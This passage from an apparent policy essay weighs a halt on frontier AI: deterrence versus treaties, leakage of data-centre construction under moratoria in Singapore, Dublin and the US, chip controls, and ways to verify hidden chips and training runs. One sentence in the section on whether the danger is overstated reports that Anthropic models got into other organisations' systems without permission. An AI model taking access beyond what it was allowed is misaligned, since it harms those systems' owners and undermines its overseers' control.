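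Some supporters of a treaty accept much of MAIM's reasoning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a standoff based on sabotage could arise by default. MIRI's essay proposes that countries make their threats earlier, over chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can see. That would be close to enforcing MIRI's draft treaty without countries having signed it. The draft also permits military attack as a last resort, so its supporters cannot object to threats of force in principle. The treaty's advantage is that countries would agree in advance on what is forbidden, and inspectors would check for violations.

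Hendrycks and Khoja do not reject agreements either. They describe deterrence as the "scaffolding" for agreements that countries can enforce, and doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. Their case for MAIM is therefore a better argument against a treaty without enforcement than against treaties in general.

Other critics of sabotage do not want a halt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the AI race. These measures would be useful whether or not anyone signs a treaty, but they mainly address threats from hostile states and would do less about a superintelligence that its own makers could not control.

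### Is the danger overstated?

If AI never becomes powerful enough to decide wars or escape human control, a halt would delay new medicines and other benefits for little gain. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, has argued for years that today's kind of language model will not reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to make more capable systems safe.

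Others doubt that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive advantage. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon, in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to build it first. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the leader's advantage may stay small, that rivals may steal its models, and that rivals' nuclear weapons may still deter an attack. These are good reasons to worry less about losing a race, and they weaken the case for racing at least as much as the case for a treaty. They do not show that anyone could control ASI, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that a misaligned AI could be a catastrophe for everyone.

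Doubts about how capable AI will become look weaker than they did a few years ago, because models like Mythos Preview can already do security work that few people can. The evidence on whether AI can be controlled is less clear. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Sceptics can call these ordinary security failures that companies will learn to prevent, while supporters of a halt can call them early signs of something much worse. The sceptics would have a stronger case if such incidents became rarer as models grew more capable.

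Scher and colleagues answer that governments should not need certainty before they act. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and a sceptic would have to be confident that this and many similar estimates are far too high. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think a shorter pause of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably oppose a halt that might last for decades and still support less burdensome precautions, such as tracking large stocks of chips.

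## Does stopping construction in one place move it to another?

A company that cannot build a data centre in one place can often build it in another. Leakage is the share of the stopped activity that moves elsewhere. If a country blocks 10 gigawatts of data centres, and companies build 8 gigawatts more abroad than they otherwise would have, leakage is 80%.

Leakage happens in two ways. In relocation, the same companies build elsewhere, as when a data-centre developer turned down in Virginia builds in Georgia. In replacement, rivals catch up, as Chinese AI developers might if American ones stopped. A policy can prevent one but not the other. For example, a ban on exporting American chips could keep Microsoft from moving its data centres to Malaysia, but Huawei would still make its own chips.

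### From a local stop to the world total

The effect of a restriction on the world total depends on three numbers:

World cut = share of building covered × depth of the cut × (1 − leakage)

The share covered is the fraction of the world's planned construction that the restriction applies to, and the depth is the fraction of that construction it stops. If a restriction covers half of the world's planned construction and stops all of it, but 80% of that construction moves elsewhere, the world total falls by 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 10%.

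Recent forecasts allow a rough calculation for the United States. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect the world to add a little over 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that their firm, SemiAnalysis, expects about 38 of those gigawatts, or about 76%, to be American. The leakage figures in the table are assumptions.

| What stops in 2027 | Share covered | Depth | Leakage | World cut |
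|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the world's building | 50% | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| All American building | 76% | 100% | 80% | 15% |
| All American building | 76% | 100% | 32% | 52% |
| American sites not yet under construction | 76% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

Leakage of 80% from a complete American stop looks implausible in the first year or two, because other countries would have to build about 42 gigawatts in 2027 instead of the 12 they plan. Even doubling their planned building would be hard at short notice, and it would result in leakage of 32%. They could build more later, once they had built power stations and trained workers, so leakage from a long stop would probably rise with time.

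The last row shows why depth matters too. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimates that roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest American markets is already under construction. A law that stopped only new approvals would have little effect on that capacity. Construction has not started on most of the 62 gigawatts that the paper forecasts the United States will add in 2028, so the same law would reduce that year's additions much more.

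The main weakness of the local moratoria of 2026 has been their lack of depth. SemiAnalysis's September and October estimates of how much capacity they would delay imply a depth of only about 8–11%. Developers who can carry on building have no reason to move, so the small number of relocations so far is weak evidence of how many a stricter rule would cause.

### How economists measure leakage

Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy for decades. If Europe makes polluters pay for carbon dioxide, a steelmaker may close a plant in Germany and expand one in Turkey. Also, when Europe burns less oil, the world price falls, and people elsewhere burn more. Similarly, if American companies bought fewer chips, buyers in other countries could get them sooner and more cheaply, even if no American company moved abroad.

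Estimates of carbon leakage are mostly low. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) pooled 25 modelling studies and found typical leakage of 5–25%, with a mean of 14%, when countries did not tax the carbon in imports. Studies of actual policies have often found even less. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019), for example, found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had moved manufacturing emissions abroad.

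These percentages are a poor guide to data centres. The carbon price was a small part of most manufacturers' total costs, and European governments gave industries exposed to foreign competition many of their permits free. A moratorium bans construction, so a developer cannot stay by paying a little extra. Cement is also expensive to ship, while a data centre's output can be sent by cable for almost nothing.

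The method is more useful than the numbers. A researcher has to estimate how much companies would have built in both places without the restriction, usually by looking at similar places or companies that it did not affect, and compare that with what they did build. A researcher who only counted new buildings across the border would mistake the effects of the industry's many other changes over the same period for effects of the restriction.

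### Singapore and Johor

Singapore is the most often cited example of relocation. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land, water and electricity. DCD's *After the moratorium* (2022) calls the pause "implicit" and dates its official end to January 2022. The city had more than 70 data centres totalling about 1,000 MW in 2021, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022).

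Data-centre development then grew rapidly in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. By February 2024 Johor had more than 1,500 MW of capacity, counting everything from working sites to early plans, and DC Byte (2024) found that companies had added most of it in the previous three years. Current plans would take the state to 7,000 MW, eight times its present level, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The article describes Johor as the main beneficiary of Singapore's pause and values the gain at $35 billion.

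How much of this would otherwise have gone to Singapore? iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that the city added 768 MW between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 MW a year. At that pace, a three-year pause would have displaced about 450 MW. Dividing Johor's growth by this figure gives very different answers depending on which sites one counts:

| Capacity counted in Johor | MW | As a share of 450 MW |
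|---|---|---|
| Working sites in an early count | 200 | 44% |
| Working sites in 2026 | About 875 | 194% |
| All sites and plans, February 2024 | 1,500 | 333% |
| All sites and plans, 2026 | 7,000 | 1,556% |

Leakage can exceed 100% if the new location is cheap enough to attract projects that nobody would have built in the old one. But 1,556% is absurd as an estimate of what the pause caused. Singapore stayed strict after 2022. It announced room for at least 300 MW more only in May 2024, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*. But even counting all five of those years gives only about 750 MW, a little over a tenth of Johor's plans.

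Some of Johor's growth almost certainly came from the pause. It began soon after Singapore stopped giving approvals, and DC Byte found that Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore on the opposite side from Johor, also grew quickly. The Edge Singapore reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Sea Group, a Singaporean internet company, took most of Johor's first 200 MW. Both have large offices in Singapore and might well have rented space there without the pause.

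But Johor also has cheap land and power, and demand for AI computing rose everywhere from 2023. Chinese companies also rented abroad because American export controls kept the best chips out of China. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warns that new American limits on chips could hurt the Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese customers. Singapore's moratorium probably accounts for Johor's first few hundred megawatts and helped it establish itself, but most of the later growth has other causes.

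The relocation also took time, so anyone measuring leakage in 2020 would have found almost none. JLL, a property consultancy, notes that Google and other large companies were still opening sites in Singapore in 2022, and Meta planned to open one in 2023, because they had started before the approvals stopped.

### Dublin and Amsterdam

Dublin's limits came from its electricity grid. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to favour data centres outside crowded parts of the network and those that could generate their own power. EirGrid, which runs the national grid, then effectively closed the Dublin area to new applicants until about 2028.

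Data centres in Ireland nevertheless kept growing. Figures from the country's Central Statistics Office imply that their average power use rose from about 460 MW in 2021 to about 790 MW in 2024, and their share of metered electricity from 14% to 22%. Companies with older connection agreements could keep filling their sites, as they did in Singapore. Some developers turned to the gas network and planned their own power stations, so the grid limits shifted part of the demand from the electricity grid to gas without moving the buildings. In December 2025 the regulator set terms for new connections that require large sites to provide generation or batteries.

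London, Frankfurt, Madrid and Milan all gained data centres in the same period, but demand was rising across Europe and they would have added some anyway. Dublin is therefore weak evidence about where construction goes after a grid limit, although it is good evidence that such a limit takes years to have an effect.

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres for about a year from July 2019. Amsterdam then allowed a further 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 MW) of capacity by 2030, in chosen areas. A developer who expects a pause to end in a year may wait, which delays construction but leaves the long-run total almost unchanged.

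A later Dutch case is closer to a real refusal. Meta planned a data centre of about 200 MW at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, and suspended it in March 2022 after political opposition. In the same month, its plan for a €1 billion site at Talavera de la Reina in Spain became public. Meta must have been working on the Spanish site well before the Dutch one failed, so it may have wanted both rather than replaced one with the other. The Dutch government also restricted very large data centres nationally that year but left two northern areas open to them, so other companies could still build in the Netherlands.

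### American projects that moved

The clearest American case is in Boulder City, Nevada. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, reports that the city's planning commission voted 6–1 against a proposed data centre in May 2026. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the Townsite Data Center on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. Federal approval within a month of the vote suggests that the developer was already pursuing both sites, but the refusal still seems to have decided which one it used. If so, nearly all the construction the city refused moved to a site a few miles away.

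Kump describes other ways round local opposition. West Virginia exempts certified data centres from county and town rules. Elsewhere, the Bureau is considering at least 35 applications related to data centres, on more than 24,000 acres of federal land. A poor county may also accept a project that a richer one has turned down, because it wants the tax revenue. A spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned after the November ballots that investment would go "to other communities that have not shut themselves off". The group has an interest in saying so, but investment probably does move this way between neighbouring counties.

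Larger projects are harder to follow. The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, would have covered 22 million square feet beside a Civil War battlefield. According to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026), the developer QTS ended the project in July 2026, after a court voided the county's approval. QTS builds in many places, so it's hard to tell which of its later sites, if any, replaced this one.

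Developers also move projects that no one has refused. In Spanish Fork, Utah, the city council changed its rules in September 2026 to allow a data centre with its own power supply. Days later the developer told the city it was abandoning that site and appeared to be considering another in the same city, according to the Daily Herald's *Data center applicant tells Spanish Fork it plans to move project location* (2026). If the council had voted no, the refusal would have seemed to cause the move. A list of refused projects that later moved elsewhere will therefore overstate leakage unless someone also counts how often approved projects move.

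### Scarce chips and scarce sites

Leakage depends on what is holding back construction in the rest of the world. Economists can express this with two quantities. When one place stops building, data-centre space becomes scarcer and its price rises. The higher price encourages developers elsewhere to build more, and it also persuades some customers to do without. For a small restriction:

Leakage = extra building elsewhere ÷ (extra building elsewhere + demand that disappears)

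Both quantities respond to the same rise in price. If that rise leads developers elsewhere to add 3 gigawatts and customers to give up 1 gigawatt, leakage is 75%.

Suppose first that chips are the scarce input, and that other countries have spare land, power and builders. Factories make a fixed number of chips, and somebody will want to use every one. Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and lose value quickly, so their owners would pay much more for a building rather than leave them in a warehouse. Almost no demand disappears, so leakage is close to 100%. A moratorium in Ohio then changes where chips run, but not how many run worldwide.

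Now suppose that chips are plentiful but every possible site has a long queue for power. Developers elsewhere are already building as fast as they can, so they cannot add much more when Ohio closes. Most of the lost capacity is not replaced while the queues last, and leakage might be well below half.

The world has recently looked more like the second case. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. AsiaOne reports a JLL estimate that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, partly because of grid connections, equipment and local objections. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028, ahead of sites and power. If they are right, a moratorium passed in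 2027 would move more construction elsewhere than the same moratorium would have in 2025.

Distance would do little to stop construction from moving elsewhere. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models where new data centres could go if companies could choose regions with plenty of energy and send the work there. The share of capacity that remained delayed rose by only about 3% when answers were required within 50 milliseconds instead of 100. Training is even easier to move, since no user is waiting for a reply. In the same model, choosing sites this way cut the carbon emissions of new capacity by 37.9%, so relocation would not necessarily mean using dirtier electricity. However, companies would need governments to let them build data centres and send data across borders, and many governments restrict both.

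Places that attract data centres can also start to restrict them. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a forecast that data centres could use about 40% of Johor's electricity by 2035. The state has already banned the types that use the most water and now expects developers to show where their power will come from. A property analyst interviewed for the article said investment might start to move on to Thailand. *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026) describes protests in 15 European countries and resistance in Chile and India.

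Leakage can be negative if one restriction encourages others, because the places that might have received the work also build less. People who want America to set an example hope this will happen, though Johor's residents have reasons to worry about water and electricity regardless of what America does.

Thousands of other counties can take a project that one county blocks. But no other country has the spare grid capacity to take 38 gigawatts a year from the United States, which is more than five times Johor's total planned capacity. Relocation is therefore a strong objection to a local moratorium whose purpose is AI safety, and a weaker one to a national moratorium, at least for the first few years.

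### Does a pause buy six months?

Rivals can catch up even if no construction relocates. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that this would take about six months if the United States paused alone, and a couple of years under an agreement between only the United States and China. They compared released models on a public index of test scores to measure how far behind each follower was, and assumed that it would need that long to catch up.

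The Chinese gap has not changed enough since then to overturn the estimate. Measurements in 2026 range from about three to eight months, so six is still a reasonable middle figure, though a gap of three months would not be surprising.

The time a follower needs to catch up depends on its speed as well as the size of the gap. A follower *g* months behind that moves at *r* times its earlier speed would catch up in *g* ÷ *r* months. If Chinese developers kept their usual pace, they would close a six-month gap in six months. If they slowed to half that pace because they had no new American models to learn from, it would take a year. If American researchers and chips moved to China and raised the pace by half, it would take four months.

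The safety benefit depends on how much later anyone reaches a dangerous level, which also depends on what happens after the follower catches up. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months of work beyond today's American frontier, and China is six months behind that frontier. China then has 30 months of work left. If the United States stopped and China worked at the American pace, China would reach dangerous AI six months later than the Americans would have. At three-quarters of that pace, it would need 40 months, a delay of 16 months.

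A complete American pause could plausibly slow frontier AI development, because Chinese developers would have to invent methods rather than copy them, which is harder, and Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. But chip shortages have so far left Chinese models only months behind, and AI systems that do more of the research could speed up every developer that has them. A delay of three to 18 months seems a fair range, though both figures involve a good deal of guesswork.

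The MIRI estimate is also for a pause in AI development, which is much stricter than a moratorium on building data centres. Under a moratorium, American companies would keep their existing chips and go on training. Chinese developers would have to catch up with companies that were still advancing, so replacement would take longer than six months. For the same reason, a moratorium would delay dangerous AI less than a pause would.

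Replacement is quicker within the United States. If one company stops, another can overtake it within months and may also take over its power contracts, chip orders and staff. A national rule therefore does more than one company's promise, even if both stop the same number of projects at first.

### Why control chips instead of sites

A data centre can go almost anywhere with enough electricity, but a company that moves from Ohio to Malaysia still has to get its chips from the same few suppliers. If the supply of chips is limited, moving the data centre does not increase it. This is the main reason people who want to limit AI worldwide prefer to act on chips.

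A cap on chip production reduces the number of chips in the world, so relocation cannot undo it, whereas an export ban by itself only affects who gets them. If the United States banned exports and kept building at home, American data centres would absorb many of the chips that foreigners could no longer buy, and construction would shift to the United States. The Sanders bill combines an export ban with a stop on construction, which would leave American companies with few places to put new chips. They would probably order fewer, and production would fall.

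The Star reports that American limits on chips could threaten data-centre projects in Johor, Malaysia, even though American officials have no say over building permits there. By contrast, a town council's refusal to allow construction doesn't restrict projects outside the town.

A limit on new chip production would leave the very large stock of existing chips in place. Their owners could still ship them to another country or rent them out over the internet. A Chinese developer, for example, can train a model on rented chips in Johor without importing any. A rule on chip sales would prevent this only if it also covered remote use.

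Chips made outside the controlled supply chain, mainly by Huawei, are another gap. Limiting Nvidia and TSMC prevents relocation but gives China a stronger reason to build its own chip factories. According to earlier work cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), buyers respond to controls in the short term by smuggling chips, using uncontrolled ones or renting computing from others, and later learn to make do with larger numbers of weaker chips. The paper reports that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI chip clusters, and China had about 15%. Joint controls by the two countries would cover around 90% of that performance, while American controls alone would leave China's share free to grow.

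The last gap is that researchers, training methods and stolen models can still cross borders. Over a few years, this could matter more than a few extra data centres.

### Evidence that would settle it

Two tests of whether construction relocates have just begun. Loudoun County in Virginia, the world's best-known data-centre hub, paused approvals of data centres and electrical substations for 12 months in November 2026 (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). In Texas, regulators froze environmental permits on 21 September. That freeze also holds up projects that planned to generate their own power and had escaped the earlier pause on grid connections. The state's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to stop approvals until the legislature passes new protections. Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to account for almost 30% of the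 capacity added in the United States in 2028, so a long freeze there would show up in national figures.

Researchers would need a list of every project in Texas and Loudoun when the restriction began, with its developer, megawatts, permits and expected opening date. They could then compare how much each developer built elsewhere with how much similar developers built who had nothing planned in either place. If the affected developers added about as much in other states as they lost, and the comparison group did not change its plans, relocation would be nearly complete. If the affected developers' national totals fell and stayed down for two or three years, relocation would be low. Much of this information is in public permits, but developers often use shell companies to hide their identity, and the best records are sold privately by firms such as SemiAnalysis.

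Chip data would help show whether a moratorium had reduced total computing power or only moved it. Companies could report how many chips they have in storage and how many orders they have cancelled or sent to another site. Idle chips after a moratorium would mean that sites were scarce and leakage was low, at least for a while. If the chips went straight into buildings elsewhere and world shipments did not change, the moratorium would have had no effect on total computing power. Rental prices would also help distinguish these cases, since they should rise if capacity has disappeared.

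Measuring replacement would require giving the same unpublished tests to the best American and Chinese models every few months, including models that companies have not released. The results would be most informative during a real delay by the leading American developers. If Chinese progress slowed when there was nothing new to copy, a pause would gain more time than the present gap. If it continued at the same rate or faster, a pause would gain about six months or less.

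## Can hidden chips and forbidden training be found?

If a treaty limits chips or training runs, each government will want proof that the others are complying. Inspectors would have to count new chips as they leave the factory, locate the chips already sold, search for undeclared data centres, and check what the declared chips are computing. Counting new chips looks feasible with fairly ordinary inspections. Small hidden sites may be impossible to find reliably, and the devices that would let a data centre keep running under inspection are still in development.

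Many current designs draw on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model). Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, and that developers keep enough records to prove how they trained it. Governments would also track chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible but that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do the same job, which is still broadly true two years later.

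### Counting new chips at the factory

So few factories make AI chips that inspectors could be present at all of them, record each chip's identity at the packaging plant and track it to a declared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with cameras and identity marks that are hard to fake.

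No treaty inspector tracks AI chips today. Manufacturers have their own production and sales records, and American officials have secretly put location trackers in a few shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. A treaty would need a shared register of chips and permanent teams of inspectors at the factories, including the Chinese ones that make Huawei's chips. The inspectors would learn how many chips each customer had ordered and how many came out faulty, figures that manufacturers prefer to keep secret.

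Koopmanschap and Barten consider this step technically solvable because governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible, and that even a simpler factory would be easier to find than a hidden data centre. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably the harder part.

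### Locating the chips already sold

Epoch AI used public information to identify the companies that owned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in one of its counts. It attributed about 1.1 million of the others to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know which building it is in.

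Governments should do better than Epoch AI, since they can demand records it has never seen. The most detailed recent analysis is AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. The project's forecasters estimate the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in giant data centres, and investigators could trace the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say about 99% of AI computing power is in large sites that owners could declare.

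These figures look optimistic for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate equal to about a third of its computing power. The buyers have good reason to hide these chips. An amnesty for anyone who registered smuggled chips might reveal many of them, but the American government would have to accept that its export controls had failed for those chips. Scher and colleagues would not rely on voluntary registration anyway, because each side would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

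### Chips that report their own location

An alternative is to have chips show where they are. In the most discussed method, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. Measurements from several servers can therefore often show which country a chip is in, though not which building.

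*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly favour tracking as a way to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. It is one of three chip-security bills that Congress may add to its annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December 2026.

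The act does not necessarily require location signals. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors came.

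The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, one of its members, seems to disagree in private. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

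Location checks would help a treaty less than they help export controls. The act covers chips that go abroad, so it would not give China any information about chips in Texas. Chips kept offline cannot respond to the checks, and Scher and colleagues note that owners of existing chips could decline to install the new software. A government running a secret project on its own network could avoid the checks much more easily than a smuggler who wants to rent chips to customers online.

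The checks would also reveal where a country keeps its computing power, which could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Searching for undeclared sites

The largest data centres are hard to hide. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs as much electricity as the population of Seattle, more land than 450 football pitches and a few thousand construction workers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. When Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county, spotted a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

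Smaller sites are harder to spot from above because their cooling equipment, the main visible sign, looks more ordinary. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of sites that nobody has tried to hide. The running times use the same assumptions as those given earlier for the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
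|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on a small building | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same signs on a far larger scale | 7 hours | 5 months |

The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every smaller one. The sample contained only four of these smaller sites, so the exact cut-off is uncertain, and intelligence agencies have better images. Still, a building housing a cluster of 1,000 chips, enough to break the MIRI draft's limit, would probably look like any other commercial building.

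Electricity records have a similar limit. An AI data centre draws steady power day and night, while most offices and shops use less at night. But paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier survey that estimated there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site of that size, even including the mills, smelters and mines. But millions of businesses use as much power as 100 chips, and inspectors could not visit them all.

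Satellites can observe a country's data centres without its permission, which makes them a valuable independent check, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Electricity records require the government's cooperation and would also expose how active the country's factories were. Neither reveals who is using a site, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

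A hidden data centre's purchases and workers may reveal it even if the building does not. A large site needs transformers, cooling plant and specialist contractors, and inspectors could ask suppliers where they had sent unusual orders. Hiding a site usually involves more suppliers and workers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research, with a separate group for covert projects.

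Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. If each of 300 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did so that year. With 50 people, the chance would be 39%. Real chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them all. If AI systems took over more of the research, there would also be fewer people who could blow the whistle.

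Whistleblower programmes could start quickly because they need no new technology, but they would expose company secrets unless inspectors kept to a narrow list of questions. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employer could not easily prevent a report.

### How large could a secret project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively tried to conceal them, though sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They treat the million or so chips with no known owner as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. They also found that eight detailed verification proposals focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

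The AI Futures Project's missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips out of 20.2 million. If they were all equivalent to H100s and worked together, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks. The forecasters think such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) and gain a decisive advantage. The two estimates are compatible because Grok 4 is a long way from superintelligence and a secret project would have few spare chips for experiments. But "more than a decade" is much less certain than the chip count, because it depends on several guesses about how AI research works.

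*Plan A* lets legal projects keep advancing under supervision, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project could not keep pace with them. A full halt would stop the legal projects from advancing, so a covert one could take the lead with far fewer chips.

A determined government could probably hide tens of thousands of chips for a while. Hiding several hundred thousand in one place seems unlikely to work, though spreading them over many sites might make it easier. Verification could therefore rule out a secret data centre the size of Colossus 2 with fair confidence, but not a secret training run above 10^24 FLOP.

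### Checking what declared chips are computing

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they still have to find out what it is doing without stealing the owner's models. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches, which they would combine with whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary espionage.

The chip itself could record which code and data produced each model. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved basic software, which could sign a certificate containing that record. This method gives the clearest view of the computing, and leading chip designers already offer or plan some of the necessary features. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a version of this method in a pilot with Anthropic to test models confidentially. But security researchers keep finding ways to break such features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions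 in 2024. Fixing a hardware flaw usually means replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices that record the traffic between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but the data centre's owner must later show that the declared work matches it. Devices that record traffic within a data centre would reveal more, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

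Simpler sensors could measure each chip's power use. If a company declares work that should take 60% of its chips' capacity, but their power use implies 90%, it would have to explain the difference. Inspectors would also rerun random pieces of the declared work, as Shavit proposed, to see whether they got roughly the same result. Engineers could fit these sensors to existing chips, but might need millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

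Both sides have to trust whatever equipment does the checking. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters", where the inspectors supply and guard the chips and the owner controls what information leaves the cluster, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail". In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues considered physically isolating volunteer auditors so that they could examine more information without leaking it. Their design also includes factory inspections, a chip register, cameras and inspectors on site.

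Tamper-evident enclosures would show whether anyone had opened a server or disturbed a sensor. Engineers find it much harder to build tamper-proof enclosures, which would have to prevent interference altogether. Some designers would go further and make servers block unapproved work. Inspectors would then have less to check, but whoever controlled the approvals could switch off a rival's data centres, so several parties would probably have to agree to any shutdown.

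### The arithmetic of random inspections

Inspectors would not have to examine every declared chip. Suppose that 1% of them took part in a forbidden run, and that inspectors choose 300 at random. Each choice has a 99% chance of missing the run, so the chance of catching at least one chip is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips that took part in the training run, and hardly at all on the total number of chips. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip that took part, inspectors need to check about three divided by that share. A run on 0.1% of the chips would require about 3,000 checks. A run on a cluster of 1,000 chips, out of a world total of 20 million, would require about 60,000, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable if machines can do most of it.

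The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a chip used in the forbidden run. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks give a 78% chance of finding the run instead of 95%. Inspectors must also choose each chip at random. AI chips often come in racks of 72, and a forbidden run would probably fill whole racks. If inspectors saved time by examining every chip in four racks, they would check nearly 300 chips but have only about a 4% chance of finding the run.

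False alarms are another problem. If one in 1,000 checks of honest chips wrongly indicates a violation, 300 such checks have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a routine way to ask for an explanation and check again before anyone accused a nuclear power of cheating.

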